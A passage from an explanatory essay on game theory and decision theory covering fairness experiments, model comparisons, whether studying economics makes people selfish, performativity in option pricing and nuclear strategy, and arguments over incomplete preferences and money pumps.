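*x* − α(*y* − *x*) if she is behind, and *x* − β(*x* − *y*) if she is ahead,

where α is at least as large as β. A responder offered a share *s* of the money gets *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so she accepts only if *s* is at least α/(1 + 2α). With α = 1 she rejects anything below a third. The same woman might sell at a very unequal price in a competitive market, where refusing would not make the outcome equal.

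People also care about intentions. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) let some proposers choose only between keeping 8 of 10 points and one alternative. When the alternative was an even split, 44% of responders rejected the 8–2 division. When the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10, 9% rejected it. The division was the same in both cases, so a dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain the difference.

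### How much does each model explain?

Researchers used to compare these models on small collections of games, which they might have chosen for their interesting results. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 2,416 computer-generated games with two choices per player and reports 93,460 decisions. Participants got no feedback between games, so the study measures how people play before they can learn from results.

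Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs, and used it as an estimate of how much anyone could predict. They then scored each model by its *completeness*, on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and the network gets 100%:

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with mistakes and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, also allowing for beliefs about others' mistakes | 86% |
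| Level 2, with both kinds of mistakes varying by game | 96% |
| Mixed levels, with all of these varying by game | 97% |

The last two models use neural networks to estimate how a game's complexity affects people's reasoning. Participants made more mistakes when the best choice was harder to work out. In a second experiment with 500 new games, they were also slower and less confident in the more complex ones, though these correlations were weak.

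Nash equilibrium scores badly partly because it assumes that players make no mistakes. In the 2024 preprint of the study, quantal response equilibrium, which adds only a parameter for mistakes, reaches 76.5%. The test is also limited because the largest possible bonus was 50 cents and the researchers left out games like matching pennies, in which the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. The study is therefore not evidence against the results from tennis and football.

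In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) used a language model to simulate players. They gave it instructions describing different depths of reasoning and chose the mixture that best reproduced human choices in a few existing games. They then generated 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the paper's March 2026 version, the simulated players assigned 1.38 times as much probability to people's actual choices as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model.

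Nash equilibrium seems to have done at least as well as cognitive hierarchy here, perhaps because many of the games had a dominant strategy. The ranking of models therefore depends on which games researchers include. The simulation is also less useful for explaining choices than for predicting them, because nobody can easily tell which of the language model's many learned patterns produced a particular choice.

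### Wrong payoffs or too little practice?

Defenders of game theory can answer most of the results that contradict it in two ways. The first is that payoffs are utilities, while experimenters control only money. A responder who rejects an offer of 20% may prefer nothing to an insulting offer, in which case the rejection is rational and the proposer was right to fear it. Roth interprets the 1952 RAND bargaining study as an early example of the concern that players who care about fairness may not be playing the game the experimenter intended.

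This defence makes the theory untestable if we infer people's utilities from the choices we want to explain, because any strategy can then be the best one for somebody. To test the theory, we can estimate utilities in one game and use them to predict choices in another. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, someone who rejects an offer of 20% must have an α above ⅓, so she should also reject 20% when the proposer's alternative was worse for her. Falk and colleagues found that many people don't behave this way, which is evidence against that utility function. We can add intentions to the model, but then we need a fresh test of the new version.

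Experimenters can control for attitudes to risk more directly by paying people in lottery tickets. In 1979 Roth and Michael Malouf gave bargainers tickets that each added a 1% chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who maximizes expected utility should treat the number of tickets as her payoff, whatever her attitude to risk. But this method doesn't control for envy or fairness, and it relies on the independence axiom, which people violate in some choices between gambles.

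The other defence is that beginners haven't learned the game yet. Nash's mass-action interpretation required only that players learn from experience, and Flood, in *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*, was already studying how players improve over many rounds, using a model first developed for rats. The results from the markets and Nagel's game support Ken Binmore's later argument that we should expect the theory to work only when the game is simple, the rewards are adequate and people have enough time to learn.

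In 1995 Roth and Ido Erev used a simple learning model to explain why practice moves play toward the theory's prediction so much less in the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects a tiny offer loses very little, so she learns slowly to accept it, while a proposer whose tiny offer is rejected loses nearly the whole sum and quickly learns to offer more. Hardly any proposers are still making small offers by the time responders might have learned to accept them.

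The claim that people learn to play an equilibrium given enough time is also untestable if "enough time" just means however long that takes. Researchers can make it testable by specifying in advance how people learn and how many rounds they will play. The prediction could then turn out to be wrong, but it would cover only people who get that much practice. Bidders in a country's first spectrum auction, for example, have to bid without it.

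## Has the theory changed the behaviour it describes?

People can learn to play a game from the theory as well as by practising. Morgenstern worried in his 1928 book that a published economic forecast changes what people do and so becomes wrong. Nash looked for predictions that would still hold once people knew them, but his work doesn't show whether teaching and using the theory has changed behaviour in practice.

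Sociologists call such an effect *performativity*. In the 1950s the philosopher J. L. Austin used "performative" for statements such as "I apologise", which do something instead of reporting it. In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, which he thought "performs, shapes and formats the economy". MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, separates several claims within this idea:

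- People use the theory when they act, as a trader does who looks up a model's price before making an offer.
- Using it changes the outcome.
- The change makes the theory more accurate, or less accurate. MacKenzie calls a change that makes it less accurate *counterperformativity*.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Markets consist of things people do, so ideas about markets are bound to play some part in them. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, finds performativity in this weak sense uninteresting. For example, phone companies hired game theorists to advise them in the American spectrum auctions, but this doesn't show that the advice changed which firms won the licences or how much they paid.

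### Does studying economics make people selfish?

Although payoffs can include concern for others, textbooks usually equate them with money or profit, and students may conclude that selfishness is normal or sensible.

In 1981 the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published experiments in which people divided tokens between a private account and a public fund. Suppose four people have ten tokens each. A token is worth 1 cent in the private account and 2 cents in the fund, but all four share the fund equally. Each person gets 20 cents if everyone contributes everything and 10 cents if nobody contributes. But someone who keeps all her tokens while the others contribute theirs gets 25 cents. In Marwell and Ames's experiments, most groups put 40% to 60% of their tokens into the fund, while first-year graduate students in economics put in about 20%.

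*How Learning Economics Makes You Antisocial* (Etzioni, 2016) presents this as a test of whether teaching economics damages people's morals. It is a poor test because many of the other subjects were still at school, so the groups differed in more than their training.

In a 1993 study by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, economics students at Cornell defected in a prisoner's dilemma about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students. In a survey of professors, about 9% of economists said they gave nothing to charity, compared with 1% to 4% in other fields. The researchers also asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope of money or report a billing error in their favour. The shift towards less honest answers was most common in a microeconomics class whose teacher specialised in industrial organization and game theory. It was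 less common in a microeconomics class taught by an expert on Maoist China, and least common in an astronomy class.

Economics may attract selfish students rather than make students selfish, and Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) explains that comparing students of different subjects can't rule this out. In 1991 John Carter and Michael Irons found that economics students were less generous than others in the ultimatum game, but that the difference was already present among first-year students. The survey of honesty avoids part of this problem by following the same people, but it measured only what they said they would do. Conversable Economist's *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person?* (2014) points out that economics may make students more willing to admit to selfishness, or to play selfishly in a classroom game, without changing how they live.

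Evidence from outside the laboratory is less damning. In 1996 Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen reported leaving envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes, though there were only 64 envelopes. *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (Schwitzgebel 2008) describes a comparison of academics who could lower their professional dues by understating their incomes. Economists cheated at similar rates to sociologists and political scientists.

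At the University of Zurich, students decide every semester whether to give a few francs to two funds for needy students. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier found that economics students gave less often than others even before attending any lectures, and that further study did not widen the gap. At the University of Washington, Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found that economics majors donated less whether or not they had taken the courses yet, which suggests that students less inclined to give choose economics, but that students of other subjects donated less after taking an economics course. Bauman warns that his own review of the literature, *Are economists selfish?*, published on Stand-Up Economist, may be biased.

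The best recent study, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi 2024), gave the same survey to 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the beginning and end of a semester. The students came from four intermediate microeconomics courses and a nutrition course. They played games for real money, guessed how others would play (also for money) and answered questions about policy. The researchers then compared the changes in the two groups. For example, if economics students' giving fell from $3.00 to $2.80 and nutrition students' giving fell from $4.00 to $3.80, the estimated effect of the economics course would be zero, even though the economics students were less generous both times.

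*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) found no discernible effect of any of the four courses on students' self-interest or on their beliefs about how selfish other people are. The only possible effect was that economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive statement about immigration. The economics students had started out slightly less generous and much more favourable to markets.

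This is good evidence that one semester of intermediate microeconomics has little effect. It doesn't settle where the initial difference came from, because students usually take an introductory course first, which might already have influenced them. *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides from an early version of the study, lists three ways teaching could have an effect: students see selfishness presented as normal, they gain an excuse for it, or they adjust their values to fit what they are studying. Any of these effects could take years to develop.

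A university could separate influence from selection by using a lottery to allocate places on an oversubscribed introductory course. Researchers would then compare the winners with the losers, including winners who dropped out, since excluding them would reintroduce selection. They would need to record what students do with money when they don't know anyone is studying them, and again several years later. They should also ask what students expect of others, because someone who has become more pessimistic may defect without having become more selfish.

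### What a name or a fine can do

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross showed in 2004 that expectations can strongly affect cooperation. They had Stanford students play the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, but called it the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. About a third cooperated in the first round under the first name and about two thirds under the second. The students were assigned to a name at random, so selection can't explain the difference. Dormitory advisers had picked out some students as likely to cooperate and others as likely to defect, but these reputations predicted almost nothing about how the students played.

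In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested whether the word "community" made people kinder by calling the same game either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The names again affected cooperation when both players chose at once, but not when one player moved first and the other saw her choice. The names therefore seem to have changed what players expected of each other more than what they wanted. Someone who is willing to cooperate if her partner does is playing a stag hunt, even if the money payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. The name then works like one of Schelling's focal points.

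Presenting a problem mathematically can have a similar influence. In 2006 Ariel Rubinstein asked students how many workers a profitable firm should lay off. When he gave them a table of profits, economics students chose the number that maximized profit much more often than students of philosophy or mathematics did. When he replaced the table with a formula, most students maximized profit whatever their subject. Students may have treated the formula as an exercise with a correct answer and forgotten about the workers.

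Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied a more lasting change at ten day-care centres in Haifa. At six of the centres, the managers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $3) for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, although economists would normally expect a fine to reduce them. Lateness stayed high after the managers dropped the fine. There was no such increase at the four centres that never had a fine.

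One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. In that case, parents became more like customers in an economics textbook, even though the textbook prediction about the fine was wrong. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that requires no change in motives. Parents may not have known how a teacher would respond to repeated lateness. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and they still knew this after the fine ended. This is an ordinary Bayesian game, in which a manager's action reveals her type.

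### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

The most closely studied case of performativity comes from finance. An *option* is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price in the future. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 in a year, and that borrowing is free. An option to buy the share for $100 in a year will be worth either $20 or nothing. You can get the same payoff by borrowing $60 and buying two thirds of a share, which will be worth $80 or $60 before you repay the loan. This takes $6.67 of your own money today, so the option should also cost $6.67. At any other price, someone could make a guaranteed profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the more expensive one.

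In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a version of this argument for share prices that change continuously, which means the trader must keep adjusting the holding. Their formula doesn't come from game theory and doesn't depend on how much risk people are willing to take. Traders can look up or measure fairly directly every number it requires except the share's *volatility*, which is how much its price fluctuates.

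The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year. *Counterperformativity* (MacKenzie and Bamford) reports that on the first day, the trader Mathew Gladstein found prices 30% to 40% above the model's. He phoned Scholes and told him the model was a joke. Scholes checked and insisted that it was right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell overpriced options. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that by the late 1970s the differences between actual prices and the model's had become too small to matter economically.

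MacKenzie and Millo's *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) argues that the Black–Scholes option-pricing formula succeeded because it changed the market, not because it described prices that already existed. But the new options exchange also let professional traders compete to sell standard contracts, which would probably have lowered prices anyway. MacKenzie and Bamford accept that nobody can tell how much of the fall in prices the formula caused.

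Stronger evidence comes from the volatilities that option prices imply, which traders can find by running the formula backwards. If the model is right, all options on the same share with the same end date should imply the same volatility. Black sold traders sheets of model prices, with instructions to look for pairs of options that implied different volatilities, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Such trading pushes the two implied volatilities together, and the main early test of the model was whether implied volatilities were equal.

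The model also helped make one of its assumptions true. Black and Scholes had assumed that traders could borrow the full price of a share, which American rules prohibited. Regulators later exempted options dealers whose shareholdings were close to the amount calculated from the model.

The good fit ended with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. In the years before, many large investors had bought *portfolio insurance*, a strategy based on the same model. It protected them from losses by selling more as prices fell. This works if one investor does it, since the model assumes that a trader's own sales don't affect the price. When many investors do it at once, their sales push prices down further and trigger more sales. The main futures contract they used fell by 29% that day, which had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ under the model's assumptions.

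Nobody knows how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. To the extent that it did, using the model made real markets less like it. Ever since the crash, options on the same share have implied different volatilities, and options that protect against a crash have cost more than the model predicts.

*On Performativity* (Brisset, 2017) argues that the model never became self-fulfilling and that the crash proves the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. This criticism is fair when applied to the model's assumptions about share prices, which traders could not make true by believing them. But option prices did fit the formula for about ten years, so the two views are partly about different things. *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, by the philosopher Uskali Mäki, makes a separate objection to using Austin's term for such cases. Saying "I apologise" is itself an apology, while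 a formula affects prices only by causing people to trade differently. MacKenzie and Bamford agree that they are describing causes.

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies published the models they used to rate bundles of mortgages and other debts. This let banks undermine the models by searching for the riskiest bundle that would still earn a high rating. Some securities later defaulted about a hundred times as often as one agency had assumed.

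### Game theory and nuclear strategy

Game theory's most alarming possible influence was on plans for nuclear war. Its main contribution was a clearer account of threats. If an enemy has already destroyed your cities, you gain nothing by destroying theirs, so a threat to do so seems no more credible than the incumbent's threat of a price war. Schelling's answer was a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose a country is considering an attack on a disputed city, which is worth 1 to it, while nuclear war is worth −100 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the attack leads to war with probability *p* and otherwise succeeds, its expected payoff is

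(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 1 − 101*p*,

which is negative once *p* is above about 1%. A defender who would never start a nuclear war deliberately might still accept a risk of that size, for instance by stationing troops where fighting could get out of control.

Strategists also applied the logic of the arms game to surprise attacks made out of fear. Their analysis suggested that a country should protect its missiles so that it would not have to fire them in haste, and it gave both sides a reason to limit defences that might make a first strike look safe.

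In *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), the historian Paul Erickson treats game theory as a collection of tools that different groups adopted for their own purposes, and he is sceptical that it dictated military policy. RAND supported game theory early on, but RAND's best-known success with the air force was Albert Wohlstetter's study of the early 1950s, which showed that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases. Wohlstetter considered the enemy's best move, as a game theorist would, but he compared costs and distances rather than solving a game.

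S. M. Amadae gives the theory a larger role in *Prisoners of Reason* (2016). Reassurance can work in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Amadae argues that by modelling the superpowers as players in a prisoner's dilemma, strategists weakened the case for relying on mutual deterrence and helped to justify plans for fighting a nuclear war, such as those in a directive that President Carter signed in 1980.

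She is right that the choice of game matters, but the military's plans are evidence against the theory having had a strong influence. Air force officers built the first combined American war plan, in 1960, from lists of targets. A few years later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, announced that the United States needed only enough weapons to destroy about a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He used this standard largely to refuse requests for more weapons, while the war plans continued to aim mostly at military targets. The theory seems to have affected how officials argued about budgets and arms control more than where they aimed the missiles. To show a stronger influence, a historian would need records of officials changing a decision after reading an analysis, when they had no other reason to change it.

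### Can a false theory make itself true?

In 2005, Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton made a general case for performativity, arguing that economic theories can fulfil themselves in three ways: organisations design their rules around a theory, people adopt its assumptions as norms, and its language directs what people notice. For example, a manager who believes that workers are lazy unless watched may install cameras. Workers who feel distrusted may then do only what the cameras can check, which seems to prove the manager right.

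Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss replied in 2009 that a false theory doesn't become true just because people act on it. Those who do tend to get bad results and give it up, and a theory may spread because it was partly true to begin with. MacKenzie agrees that most arbitrary formulas would have failed. If a mistake in Black and Scholes's algebra had doubled every option price, traders could have sold options at those prices, reproduced their payoffs at half the cost, and kept the difference until prices fell.

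Felin and Foss's reply is most convincing where someone can profit from correcting a mistake, as in that market. It is weaker in a game with several equilibria. Hunters who expect each other to hunt hare will be right, but they would also have been right if they had expected stag. The manager's mistake can last for a different reason, because a manager who watches everyone never finds out how they would work unwatched.

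Experimenters could test for this kind of influence by randomly assigning people to groups, teaching some groups that rational players choose hare and others that rational players choose stag, and letting each group play many rounds. If the groups still differed long after the lesson, the theory would have changed their behaviour, and each group would have good evidence that its lesson was correct.

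## Must a rational agent be able to compare every pair of options?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness, one of their own axioms. In their book they conceded that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor say that they find them equally good. In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought that other axioms also described people badly, but that this one was hard to accept even as a rule for how people should choose.

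Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, quote both remarks and describe a patient choosing between two treatments. She can expect 20 more years at 70% of full quality of life with the first, or 15 years at 90% with the second. Multiplying years by quality gives the equivalent of 14 years at full quality for the first and 13.5 for the second, but she may not accept that this settles the choice, and she may have no other way to settle it.

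### How a gap differs from a tie

Suppose Nora scores jobs for pay and for interest. Job A, at a law firm, gets 4 for pay and 1 for interest, or (4, 1). Job B, at a theatre, gets (1, 4). She prefers neither. She may be indifferent, or she may have a *preferential gap*, which means that she has no preference between the jobs but doesn't find them equally good.

We can distinguish indifference from a gap by slightly improving one option. Let A− be the same law job as A but with slightly lower pay and duller cases, at (3.5, 0.5). Suppose Nora also has no preference between A− and B. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer A to B, because anything better than A− would also be better than B. But she has no preference between A and B, so she must have a gap. This argument assumes that her preferences are transitive and that she has no preference she hasn't yet discovered.

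In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens show that this is one of three similar arguments for incompleteness, and work out when they succeed. They conclude that such arguments need not cast doubt on rational choice, and arguably do so only if preferences are complete. Nora's case suggests why. If she had to compare every pair, "no preference" would always have to mean indifference. Both A and A− would then tie with B, although she prefers A to A−. If she can leave some pairs unranked, her preferences are consistent, and when all three jobs are available she may take A or B but not A−.

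Completeness is less demanding than it may sound. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if you compare them, so your preferences can be complete even if you haven't already formed an opinion about every pair.

### Utility without completeness

A single utility function can't describe Nora, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. Aumann showed that a person without complete preferences still has a utility function that agrees with every preference she does have, but it also ranks pairs that she can't compare. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set *U* of utility functions can describe her preferences exactly:

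*L* ≽ *M* if and only if *L*'s expected utility is at least as high as *M*'s for every *u* in *U*.

They kept transitivity and independence but had to restate continuity, since the usual version requires a probability at which the person is exactly indifferent.

With finitely many outcomes, we can picture the proof geometrically. By independence, whether Nora prefers *L* to *M* depends only on the difference between their probabilities, which we can draw as an arrow. The arrows that represent improvements form a cone, because lengthening, shortening or adding improvements gives another improvement. We can describe such a cone with a set of linear tests that every arrow in it passes, and each test is a utility function. If preferences are complete, every arrow or its opposite lies in the cone, so the cone fills at least half of the space and one test is enough.

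Suppose Nora thinks that pay should count for between one third and two thirds of the total:

| Job | Pay | Interest | Utility if pay counts for 2/3 | Utility if pay counts for 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A− | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A ranks above A− under every weight, but B's rank depends on the weight. If the law job fell to (3, 0), however, its utilities would be 2 and 1, and Nora would prefer B.

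In *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, Duarte (2026) describes a similar contrast in physics. In textbook thermodynamics, a single quantity, entropy, determines which states can change into which others. Determining this for entangled quantum states may require comparing infinitely many quantities.

The economist Truman Bewley instead kept one utility function and allowed many probabilities for the same event. Suppose Nora thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 60%, and a ticket pays $100 if it rains. If she values every dollar equally, she prefers the ticket to any sum below $30 and prefers any sum above $60 to the ticket. She can't compare the ticket with sums in between. Bewley assumed that people keep what they have unless an alternative is better under every probability they allow, so she would buy the ticket only for less than $30 and sell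 it only for more than $60. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which uses only the lowest chance of winning, she would value the ticket at $30 whether she was buying or selling.

Karni and a colleague later combined the two approaches, allowing many utility functions and many probabilities. Karni and Vierø measure how incomplete a person's beliefs about an event are by the range of known chances that she can't compare with a bet on the event. For Nora and rain, this range is 30 percentage points, whatever the prize. They also show that investors with wider ranges respond less to price changes and have holdings that are harder to predict.

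### Gambles on incomparable prizes

Let B− be a slightly worse version of the theatre job, at (0.5, 3.5). A coin toss will decide which job Nora gets, and she can choose between two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A− | B− |
| Improved gamble | B | A |

However the coin lands, she will have no preference between the two results. Some philosophers, including Miriam Schoenfield, conclude that she need not prefer either gamble before the toss. But the improved gamble offers better jobs at the same odds. Its average scores are (2.5, 2.5), compared with (2, 2) for the plain gamble, so every utility function in her set ranks it higher.

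Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, agree that Nora should prefer the improved gamble. They reject the idea that we may always adopt now whatever attitude we know we would have with full information. For example, suppose one gamble gives A on heads and A− on tails, and another does the reverse. Nora knows that she won't be indifferent between the results once the coin lands, but she should be indifferent between the gambles beforehand.

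They also offer a positive argument, using an apple, an orange and poison. Suppose you can't compare the fruits, but you don't care whether a coin brings the apple on heads and the poison on tails, or the reverse. You feel the same about the orange and the poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
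| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble after the first swaps the poison with one fruit in the gamble above it and leaves the third state unchanged. By the sure-thing principle, you should be indifferent between each gamble and the next, so by transitivity you should also be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give you poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. So you shouldn't care which of two equally likely states gives you the apple and which the orange, even though you can't compare the two fruits.

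If Nora feels the same about her jobs, she is indifferent between the plain gamble and one that gives B− on heads and A− on tails. The improved gamble gives a better outcome than that one whichever way the coin lands. Anyone who rejects the sure-thing principle, as Allais did, can reject this argument.

People may also prefer a sure option to a gamble while being unable to compare that option with any of the gamble's possible outcomes. In one of Francis and Gustafsson's examples, you can take a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, or a gamble with an even chance of a job with $100,000 and 55 days or one with $200,000 and 5 days. You may be unable to rank the first job against either of the others, but you can still prefer it to the gamble because the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days.

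### A money pump for gaps

The best-known argument that rational people must obey the axioms is that those who don't can become money pumps. The original example, which Gustafsson retells, came from Norman Dalkey of RAND in 1955. A candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the higher status outweighs the slightly lower pay. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays much more. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can move him from full professor to assistant, then to associate, and back to full professor, leaving him $60 poorer.

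If the candidate knows what offers are coming, he can see that taking the associate post would lead him to pay to return to where he started, so he should stop at the assistant post. Other money pumps work against people with circular preferences even if they look ahead.

Nora has no circular preferences, but she might still give something up and get nothing in return. Suppose she has the law job, A, and someone offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she might accept. If the same person then offers to swap B for A−, she might accept that too, and she would end up with a worse version of the job she started with.

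Unlike the candidate, Nora doesn't prefer what she gets in either trade to what she gives up, so her preferences don't require her to make both. Gustafsson accepts this, and argues that she can protect herself by refusing the first trade. He thinks choosing A− over B can't be irrational in itself, because by then A is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B. Since the two trades together are irrational, he concludes that the first must be the mistake. He also thinks it is a mistake whether or not she makes the second, because a later choice can't change whether an earlier one was rational.

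This caution exposes her to a longer pump. Let A−− be slightly worse than A−, at (3.4, 0.4). Someone tells Nora that he will make her up to four offers for A, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. A−
2. A−−
3. B
4. B−

She can't compare A with B−, so she might accept the fourth offer or refuse it. Refusing the third offer therefore risks B−, which is worse than B, and can't get her anything she prefers to B. So she would accept the third offer and get B. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between A−− and B, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer then risks A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't get her anything she prefers to A−. So she accepts A− immediately, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

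Gustafsson's whole case depends on this argument for completeness. His money pump for transitivity assumes completeness, his money pump for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity, which he describes as only "almost" a money pump, assumes all the other axioms.

### Remembering what you turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps, replied in 2023 that people like Nora can protect themselves with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If she swaps A for B, she then refuses A− and keeps B, which she doesn't consider worse than A. In the longer pump, she won't take A−− after refusing A−, or B− after refusing B. If she refuses the first offer, she can therefore end up only with A or B, so she has no reason to accept A−.

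She never has to choose against her preferences to follow the policy, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she has turned down job A and must choose between B and C, where B is worse than A. Under the policy, she takes C. This would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and she would have kept A because she would have known that turning it down could only leave her worse off.

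Gustafsson objects that once A is gone, having turned it down is a sunk cost, and only the remaining options should matter. The objection would be strong if a past decision made Nora give up something she preferred. But the policy only determines which of two options she takes when she prefers neither. The principle that rational choice must ignore history is no more obvious than completeness. Francis and Gustafsson also acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences require more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

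Petersen (2023) formalizes a similar policy in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. At each point, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not worse at an earlier point than another currently acceptable plan. He proves that an agent who plans ahead this way never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when the results of its choices are uncertain. The proof requires only that no cycle of "at least as good" judgements contains a strict preference, which is weaker than full transitivity.

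### Should Nora commit in advance?

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences gains by committing to act as if they were complete. They consider an agent that accepts a trade only if it prefers what it would get. Suppose Nora follows this rule and faces one of two equally likely situations. In the first, she has A− and can swap it for B, after which there is a 50% chance that she can swap B for A. In the second, she has B and can swap it for A−, with no further offers. She prefers neither A− nor B to the other, so she refuses both trades and has a 50% chance of ending up with each.

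Now suppose she commits to accepting both trades in the first situation and to accepting half the time in the second. Her chance of B is still 50%, but her chance of A− falls to 25% and she has a 25% chance of A. This plan has a higher expected utility under every utility function in her set. She is also behaving like someone who has decided to give pay a weight of exactly 7/12, since at that weight A− and B tie and A is better than both.

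Thornley answers that this shows only that Nora should look ahead. If she compares whole plans and rejects any that is worse than another by every utility function, she will reject the plan of refusing everything without having to settle on 7/12. For instance, she could accept everything in the first situation and always keep B in the second, which gives a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B. Neither plan is better than the other on every weight. A short-sighted Nora might lose out, but she wouldn't notice, so the loss would give her no reason to change her preferences.

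Wentworth replies that real agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make, and that small examples hide this problem. Nora can assign probabilities to future offers, as she did here, but this becomes harder as the number of possible trades grows. Committing may not help a short-sighted agent either. Suppose she must choose between A and B. Either only choosing A would lead to a better version of B, or only choosing B would lead to a better version of A, and the two cases are equally likely. Whichever she chooses, she has a 50% chance of missing an improvement.

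Wentworth and Lorell are right that avoiding bad plans makes Nora look like a maximizer. If she can mix plans at random, any plan that no other plan beats is the best one for some fixed weighting of her utility functions. An observer who sees her follow one plan therefore can't prove that her preferences are incomplete. But this doesn't mean she had to choose that plan. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. We can predict where it will end up only once it starts walking. He also argues that there is a limit to how far an agent's past choices can fill the gaps in its preferences if it meets options it had never thought of.

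Thornley concedes that an agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. If Nora came to prefer the theatre, she would make choices that she doesn't object to now. So she may be rational to have gaps, yet have no reason to keep them.

### Do people have gaps?

Gaps in a person's preferences are hard to observe because most experimenters make people choose. Someone who picks the law job may prefer it, be indifferent, or have picked at random because she couldn't decide.

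In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) gave subjects choices in which Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences allows some patterns that theories with complete preferences rule out. About half of the subjects behaved as a general version of Bewley's theory predicts. Distorted probabilities, mistakes and intransitive indifference could not explain this behavior, which persisted with a different prize.

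*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 639 people compared gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say "I don't know". The researchers told them that their rankings would help predict which gamble they would want in a later choice made for them, and that "I don't know" answers would not count. This gave them a reason to admit uncertainty instead of guessing.

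In this experiment, 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but these gaps in preference came up in only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants rarely confused gaps with ties, since 93% reported a tie when comparing a gamble with itself. Gaps were more common between gambles that differed a lot, which makes sense if people find it hard to trade off large differences. Uncertainty about the probability of a verb did little to explain the gaps, because 37% of a separate group still reported them when told the exact probability. This fits a theory with many utility functions better than one with many probabilities. When the researchers hid some of the payments and wrote others as complicated sums, 76% reported at least one gap.

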